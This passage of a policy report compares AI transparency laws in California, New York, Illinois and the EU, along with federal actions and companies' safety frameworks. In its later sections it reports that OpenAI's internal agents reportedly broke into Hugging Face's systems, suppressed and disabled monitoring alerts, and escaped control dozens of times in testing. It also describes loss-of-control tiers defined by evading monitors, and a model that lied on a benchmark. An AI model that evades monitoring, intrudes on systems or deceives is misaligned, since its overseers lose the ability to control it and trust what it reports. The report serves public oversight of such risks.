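The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it issued its first binding requests for information that month. Each request must state its purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A request does not mean the Commission has found a violation, but a company that ignores it, or supplies false or incomplete information, risks a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, order a company to restrict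 it or withdraw it from the European market.

EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### The four regimes compared

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, also compares the three state laws. The table below adds the European Union.

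| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Models | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or named by the Commission |
| Extra duties for | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | No revenue test |
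| Public | Frameworks; a report for each release | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus redacted audit reports | Summary of training content; under the Code, some summaries of frameworks and model reports |
| Confidential | Incident reports; quarterly internal-use summaries | Same | Same | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, full frameworks and model reports |
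| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency; incident reports also to the attorney general | AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

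### The federal government

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty before any state did. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, which the three states later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

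The Commerce Department began collecting this information in early 2024 and proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that September. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Because the duty rested on an executive order, he could end it without a vote in Congress.

Some Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard". Government Technology reported that states that do not comply risk losing federal money for broadband. But an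 executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the threat did not stop New York from completing its act or Illinois from passing one. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

A federal law could replace the state rules without ending the disclosures. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would set a uniform national standard with model cards, independent audits and reporting of critical incidents within 24 hours. The National Law Review summary also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, which mainly regulates developers' conduct. It would require developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do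 so.

California, New York and Illinois all let officials accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to mandate independent audits. In California, companies that choose to follow the federal rule could then stop sending incident reports to the state. New York would still require them to send it a copy when they file the federal report. A national reporting system could therefore end California's direct supply of incident data, while New York would keep its own.

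So far the White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and set up a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, but from 2028 Illinois could fine a large developer up to $1 million for skipping the audit required there.

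## Why optimists and pessimists about AI risk can support the same rules

People who disagree sharply about the dangers of AI have several times asked for the same disclosure rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, but about two weeks after Newsom vetoed it they published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted companies to tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability, even before release, and to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow. Companies would also publish their safety cases, which are arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe, but would not need regulators to approve them. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection.

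Kokotajlo's views are further from those of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed up progress. Later in 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that the most advanced developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models regularly, and that whistleblowers and outside researchers need more protection.

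Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between optimists and pessimists is unlikely to work. Confining powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Releasing models openly would spread power, but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They describe transparency as helpful in either case, so both sides can support it without compromising.

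The argument for common ground has five premises:

1. The two sides disagree largely about facts.
2. The disclosures that a law requires would bear on those facts.
3. Disclosure is cheap and reversible enough for people who think the risk is small.
4. The evidence would come early enough for people who think the risk is large.
5. Both sides would change their minds if the evidence went against them.

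Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* says that views differ on whether and when AI could pose catastrophic risks, and that transparency rules could help policymakers decide whether more regulation is needed.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and other academics wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They did not define the phrase. In the same statement, they called for more transparency, reports of harm after release, and studies of what developers should tell the public and the government.

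Casper and colleagues replied that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it. They also pointed out that five of the statement's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta. In October 2024 its authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations.

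Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing understanding. They therefore call postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence "counterproductive".

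The two papers are closer than their tone suggests. Both accept that weak evidence can justify delaying strict rules, and both want more disclosure. Casper and colleagues mainly complain that the statement was too vague about what regulators should do. Several of the statement's authors, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, later worked on Bommasani and colleagues' California report, which led to SB 53.

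The position of Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is harder to reconcile with disclosure laws. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. Taken literally, this advice would postpone SB 53 too. But AI companies hold much of the evidence about marginal risk, so a government that followed the advice could wait a long time for that evidence.

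### Whether the disagreement is about facts

Some participants in this debate doubt that facts will settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the two camps will probably keep different worldviews and different ways of judging evidence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do no longer apply.

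The two sides may also have different values, and test results cannot resolve that disagreement. Some people regard human extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would rule out all future lives, so even a tiny chance of it matters enormously to them. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the principle that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

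However, much of the "paradigmatic" disagreement is about the future. One side expects automated AI research to cause rapid gains, and the other expects obstacles such as a shortage of real-world data to slow it down. The joint statement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests, a speculative risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Anyone who thinks of AI risk in this way has a reason to want better measurements.

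People with different values can agree on a disclosure law more easily than on a ban, because a company that must publish its test results can still release its model.

### Whether disclosures would bear on the facts

The joint statement also gives a reason to doubt that disclosures would help. It describes an attempt to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, which failed because the two sides' predictions for the next few years largely overlapped. If both sides expect the same events, companies' reports over those years may not favour either of them.

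Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* team that by 2027 or 2028 AI could match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A system card full of record scores would therefore fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tests are poor measures of real work, so a model could excel at a benchmark's software problems without being able to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team thinks the gap between benchmark scores and real work is smaller, and regards some tests, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

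More useful evidence would show how large that gap is and how much AI is speeding up research. AI companies have data on both, from their customers and their own engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a striking lack of knowledge about how criminals and other malicious users use AI. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that only one of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, the European Union, required reporting on the use and effects of released models.

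SB 53 and the later state laws focus on catastrophic risk and do not require companies to say how much AI is speeding up their research. They also leave out the gradual harms, such as inequality and the concentration of power, that Narayanan and Kapoor consider more important if AI is a normal technology. A worried legislator might therefore learn something useful about weapons and cyberattacks from the disclosures, while an optimist might learn little about the questions that divide the two sides. Broader disclosure could fill these gaps, but it would cost companies more.

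### What disclosure costs people who think the risk is small

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns in the institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping requirements for a proposed federal database would be cumbersome and collect unnecessary information. Such mandates, he says, can backfire and produce little of use. He also thinks reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. He would prefer a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

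SB 53's short list of reportable incidents is close to what Thierer recommends, and the law's heavier duties apply only to the largest companies. Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding practices on their list, such as risk assessments. *Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals that starts from the possibility of a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution, also lists reporting and transparency rules among the steps that would not significantly hinder innovation.

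In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor regard an intervention as more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harms that nobody has demonstrated, limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. SB 53 is partly a precaution, and it applies to companies that may never hurt anyone. But it leaves them free to release their models, and an elected legislature passed it, so it is a mild rule by these standards. Narayanan and Kapoor also list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research as areas where optimists and pessimists already agree.

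Anthropic backed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the business blog Digital Applied (2026). An analysis for the California State Assembly says that legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

These changes made the law less burdensome but weakened the evidence it provides. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. It has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Agreement on the general idea also leaves disputes about details. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found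 that states and countries still disagree about key definitions and about which models and companies to cover, and that such details have often held up legislation.

An optimist who accepts a disclosure law might find that it leads to the stricter rules she opposed. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not be protected from information. But Illinois adopted mandatory audits in July 2026, at least six months before California was due to publish its first summary of incident reports. An optimist therefore has some reason to worry that disclosure laws make stricter rules easier to pass whatever the disclosures reveal.

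Disclosure laws are also only partly reversible. President Trump could end the federal reporting duty by himself, but repealing a state law takes a new vote. A company cannot take back a trade secret after publishing it, although the state laws allow redactions.

### Whether the evidence comes early enough

In the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, and his two co-authors gave 2033 and 2035. Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. If California publishes its first summary of incidents in early 2027 and legislators need two years to respond, a new law might take effect a year before Kokotajlo's median date.

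A faster timetable would not help if the important events happened in secret. Both groups agreed that rapid, hidden gains in AI capability would be dangerous and that information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results must reach the public quickly. SB 53's quarterly summaries on internal use might not be enough, because the public cannot read them and a company could make a large advance between summaries.

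Some people regard disclosure as urgent because they expect rapid progress. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes the fear that companies will not have time to prepare safeguards, in which case transparency may be the only way for outsiders to find out. Others want far more than a disclosure law offers. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* discusses who should have real-time access to data centres and who should see companies' secret algorithms. Its central proposal includes an agreement between the United States and China that would not require either country to trust the other.

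During 2026 several people who had supported transparency, or had written it into law, asked for more:

- In January, a commentary in Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compared SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and institutional monitoring, and concluded that SB 53 was not enough.
- In May, Ball wrote an article with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. In Ball (2026), in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, they argue that the country lacks a strong plan against AI's dangers. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they called for mandatory safety audits and tighter controls on chip exports.
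- In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency", as Quartz (2026) reported. In its proposed framework, Anthropic (2026) wanted developers to test their models, show how they had reduced the risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with the power to act on them. OpenAI also put forward a plan for federal rules, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reproduces with comments.
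- In September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to agree on a common pace of development and let third parties verify it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they were responding to the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

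None of these proposals gives pessimists a reason to oppose disclosure. Anthropic's framework still requires companies to publish their results, and an agency needs test results before it can act on them. A weak law could still do harm if it replaced a stronger one. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to using SB 53 as the federal standard, and a national law modeled on it could override Illinois's audits. At the state level, SB 53 did not stop Illinois from going further.

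Stricter rules may have trouble keeping up too. California passed a measure in September 2026 to set up independent organisations that can test models before release, but Albergotti (2026) argues in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that such laws become outdated almost immediately.

### Whether either side would change its mind

The earlier legislature example helps show when evidence could change votes. In it, the conduct rule is worth passing when the chance of serious harm is above 25%. Suppose an optimist in the legislature puts that chance at 5% and a pessimist puts it at 60%. The ordinary test from the earlier example raises an alarm in 70% of serious cases and 20% of harmless ones, while a sharper test does so in 95% of serious cases and 2% of harmless ones. All the numbers are invented.

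| Legislator and test | Chance of serious harm after an alarm | Chance after no alarm | Can the result change the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (5%), ordinary test | 16% | 2% | No |
| Pessimist (60%), ordinary test | 84% | 36% | No |
| Optimist (5%), sharper test | 71% | 0.3% | Yes |
| Pessimist (60%), sharper test | 99% | 7% | Yes |

The ordinary test was valuable to a legislature that began at 20%, but it cannot change either of these votes, because it can change the votes only of people who start between about 9% and 47%. The sharper test can change the votes of anyone who starts between about 1% and 87%. People who start furthest apart therefore need the best evidence, and a law that produces only rough evidence may not change the votes of the people it is meant to bring together.

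Both legislators also have a reason to support the sharper test, since each thinks it will probably persuade the other. The optimist sees a 93% chance that the test will raise no alarm, in which case the pessimist would drop the rule. The pessimist sees a 58% chance that it will raise an alarm and win the optimist's vote.

But this works only if both legislators trust the test. Narayanan and Kapoor already interpret the same benchmark score differently from *AI 2027*, so real optimists and pessimists may disagree about how often a test gives false alarms as well as how to respond to an alarm.

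There is some evidence that people in this debate change their views. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, when its authors' median forecasts were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Later that year they moved them to 2030, 2033 and 2035 because of events and improvements to their forecasting model. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Anyone could judge such an assistant by using it, without a disclosure law. Digital Applied attributes Anthropic's move towards stricter rules to the pace of AI progress. These examples show that people respond to evidence, but not that they respond to evidence produced by mandates.

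It might help if the two sides agreed in advance on how to respond to particular findings. In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a model reaching a specific capability, with policy responses. People could then agree on what to do about a development without agreeing on how likely it was. Casper and colleagues thought the proposed steps towards the blueprint were too vague to be useful. SB 53 contains no such blueprint, and its yearly review does not commit legislators to respond in any particular way to what companies report.

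## What published safety frameworks show

Safety frameworks were the first documents that SB 53 produced. Anthropic published its framework for the law on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first from a major developer. A legislator can learn from a framework which dangers a company recognises and at what point it would act on them. She can compare versions to see what the company has changed, and she can sometimes tell from its releases whether it keeps its word. She cannot learn how large the danger is, because a framework is a plan for handling models that the company may not have built yet.

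### OpenAI's framework of May 2026

OpenAI has two frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy on severe risks, and in places it goes further than the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Code of Practice. OpenAI presents it as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness approach to specific regulatory obligations.

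The Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI took most of this list from the law, so it is limited evidence of the company's own concerns. Three of the categories match California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the passage on loss of control repeats the statute's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft). Harmful manipulation is one of the risks listed in the European Code.

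OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. An official could conclude that any serious test of nuclear risk has to involve the government. OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing before.

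Each of the other three categories has three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts. A tier 2 model gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process without a human. The fixed date of 2021 matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the AI tools already on sale, every new model might look like a small step, even if the models had improved greatly over time.

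The loss-of-control tiers are based on both a model's skill and its ability to evade detection. A tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people or software monitor its written reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself.

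The tiers all describe what a model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards would stop them. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the three categories with tiers, but the framework gives no figures for either. The ratings are also partly judgments, because OpenAI's tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities, and the company weighs the results with other evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was, so a high rating can reflect either strong evidence of danger or a lack of evidence either way.

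OpenAI's firmest commitments are about reviewing and publishing documents. It will review its framework every 12 months, publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. SB 53 already requires the first two. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it does not define that phrase or tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. Outsiders could therefore easily tell if OpenAI published a change late, but they would struggle to show that it had broken its promise by deploying a model.

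### The missing ratings

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tier ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project also objected that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations.

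| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on severe risks | Compliance with SB 53 and the European Code |
| Categories | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, with none for manipulation |
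| Published ratings for GPT-5.6 | High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk; below High in self-improvement | None |

The complaint about ratings is the weaker of the two. Forlini says the framework commits OpenAI to assign a tier in each of the four categories, but the manipulation category has no tiers. For the other three, OpenAI writes only that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, without expressly promising to publish the tier. The public probably lost little information about weapons and cyberattacks, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models in both areas under the Preparedness Framework.

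The complaint about loss of control is harder to answer. OpenAI writes in the newer framework that it currently estimates this risk and documents the results of its assessments in what SB 53 calls a transparency report. The law requires that report to summarize the company's catastrophic-risk assessments, and a model evading its developer's control can be a catastrophic risk. OpenAI should therefore apparently have published a summary if it assessed the risk, and it departed from the practice it had described if it did not. Its rating for self-improvement covers part of the loss-of-control category, but it does not show whether a model can deceive its developers or escape monitoring, which is largely what the loss-of-control tiers are about.

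Later events made the gap more important. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The framework lists finding and exploiting gaps in monitoring as an example of tier 2 behaviour. A published rating would have shown outsiders whether OpenAI thought its models had reached that tier, and whether it later changed its mind.

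### The February complaint and the state's lawsuit

In February, the Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

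*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI defended itself by saying the framework's wording was ambiguous. In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

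A company can thus rate a model, find that its own rule seems to require more than it has done, and publish its interpretation of the rule on the day of release. OpenAI could also have amended the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

By early December 2026 California had apparently announced no finding on either complaint. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. On 16 November the state did sue OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards.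 The alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 forbids, but the state brought its two claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that no court has ruled on the suit and that OpenAI says it is being singled out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

In the complaint, the state also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Frameworks don't include this kind of number.

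### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was for years the best-known safety framework. In it, the company promised to put certain safeguards in place or to pause if a model reached a certain capability. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited this policy as an example of the practices that the law would formalise. In December it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law.

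In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's monitoring, Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance document significantly thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. She writes that the compliance document defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Her criticism may be somewhat one-sided, since Anthropic openly valued SB 53's flexibility about how developers implement safety measures. But if she is right, the law gave legal force to the weaker of Anthropic's two documents.

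In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the core promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Two months earlier the company had welcomed SB 53 because commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). The change was not quiet, since anyone could compare the old text with the new, and critics did. In July the Future of Life Institute used its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, to urge Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back" and restore the credibility of its commitments.

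Anthropic's retreat was visible because the company had published its policy voluntarily. SB 53 contributed little, since on Gallagher's account the law did not cover the policy. Even if the policy had been the company's legal framework, Anthropic could still have dropped the pledge by publishing a revised version.

The reasons people at Anthropic gave for the change are probably more useful to a legislator than the change itself. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make the ratings less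 trustworthy, and a looser policy might produce more honest ones. Gallagher argues instead that the pledge failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. A legislature that wanted a pause rule could conclude from both accounts that the rule must cover every leading developer and that someone other than the developer should decide when a model has reached the threshold.

### Why companies write vaguely

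Suppose a company is deciding what to promise in its safety framework. It could commit not to release a model with tier 2 cyber capabilities until an outside team has tried and failed to break the safeguards, or it could promise only "appropriate" safeguards. Six months later, a new model reaches tier 2, a competitor has just released something similar, and the outside team needs another eight weeks. If the company made the specific commitment, it must wait, break the law, or rewrite its framework and publicly explain why. It could release the model that week and say it complied if it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

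SB 53 does not reward firmer promises. Vague wording also reduces a company's legal risk under the law's ban on misleading statements, because it is hard to prove that the company's safeguards were not "appropriate". In a 2024 passage that Gallagher quotes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for very large training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

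A company is easier to catch when it breaks a specific promise. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anyone who knew the rule and the score could see the conflict, so xAI had to argue publicly that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

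Google made a less exact commitment, to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The framework does not define how large an increase is material or require the company to publish new evaluations at once, so outsiders could not easily tell whether Google had met its commitment.

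Not all vagueness is strategic. A company that cannot yet measure long-range autonomy cannot honestly promise to act at a particular score, and OpenAI's admission that its manipulation work is exploratory is more useful than an invented threshold. A precise number can also mislead. xAI later released another model that scored 49%, just under its limit, but a one-point margin is too small to show that this model was safe and a model at 51% would have been dangerous.

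Companies also have some reasons to be specific. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework, and a reputation for safety may help win customers and staff. But the institute also asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and criticised it for withdrawing the pause pledge, which a company that had never made such a pledge would have avoided. Public scrutiny could therefore lead companies to write more specifically or less specifically.

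### Comparing frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is the most systematic comparison so far of what the frameworks commit companies to do. It scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, what it does about them, and who inside the company is responsible.

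This method shows where one company has promised less than another, even when both use the same reassuring language. The scores depend on the weights, though, and on whether an aviation standard is reasonable for a technology that nobody yet knows how to test well. They also measure only the text of a framework, so a company could score well on one that it ignores. Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that the frameworks' effectiveness was still uncertain, partly because outsiders had rarely assessed compliance.

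The study appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it could serve as a baseline. Researchers could score the documents companies have since written for the law against the same 65 criteria to see whether the law made their promises firmer or looser. Gallagher's description of Anthropic's two documents suggests looser, but one company is not enough to be sure.

### How to get more specific frameworks

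SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, but a company can address a subject in one general sentence. A stricter law could set minimum contents, such as requiring every tier to name the safeguards it triggers. Gallagher thinks such standards matter more than audits alone, because an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had. If so, the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may reveal little about companies with undemanding frameworks.

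Dean Ball, the policy analyst who proposed transparency rules with Kokotajlo, has argued that SB 53's open-endedness is a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical details, but she does not want the companies to write them either. Her model is financial accounting, in which an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for American public companies under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would choose the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods of achieving them, but no such institution exists yet.

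A smaller step would be for companies to fill in a standard table for each release, listing the tier assigned in every category, the tests behind the rating, the safeguards applied and who made the decision, with "not assessed" entered where that was true. This would have answered most of the factual questions in the September complaint against OpenAI, but it would not have settled February's argument over what the Preparedness Framework meant. Settling that kind of argument would require a regulator to publish guidance on ambiguous wording, or companies to ask for an interpretation before release.

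Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. SB 53 gives the state little power to impose a template by regulation, but New York's new AI office might be able to adopt one, and Californian officials could also read the resulting frameworks once they were published.

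## Whether evaluation results can be compared between developers

A standard table for every release would put companies' results side by side, but those results could still come from different tests, or from the same test run in different ways. Two results are comparable if a reader can attribute the difference between them to the models rather than the testing.

A legislature needs comparable evaluation results to set a threshold that applies to every developer, or to find out whether models across the industry are becoming more dangerous. Without them, it learns only how each company assesses its own models.

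### What changes a reported number

Suppose two companies give their models the same 100 biology questions and publish the scores. The company with the lower score may still have the more capable model, because the companies can differ in:

- the tools and time they allow, such as web search or hours of computing per question;
- the effort they put into drawing out the capability (elicitation), for example by trying many different prompts;
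- whether they leave the safeguards on, since a model that refuses to answer scores badly even if it knows the answers;
- the number of attempts they allow, and whether they report the average or the best;
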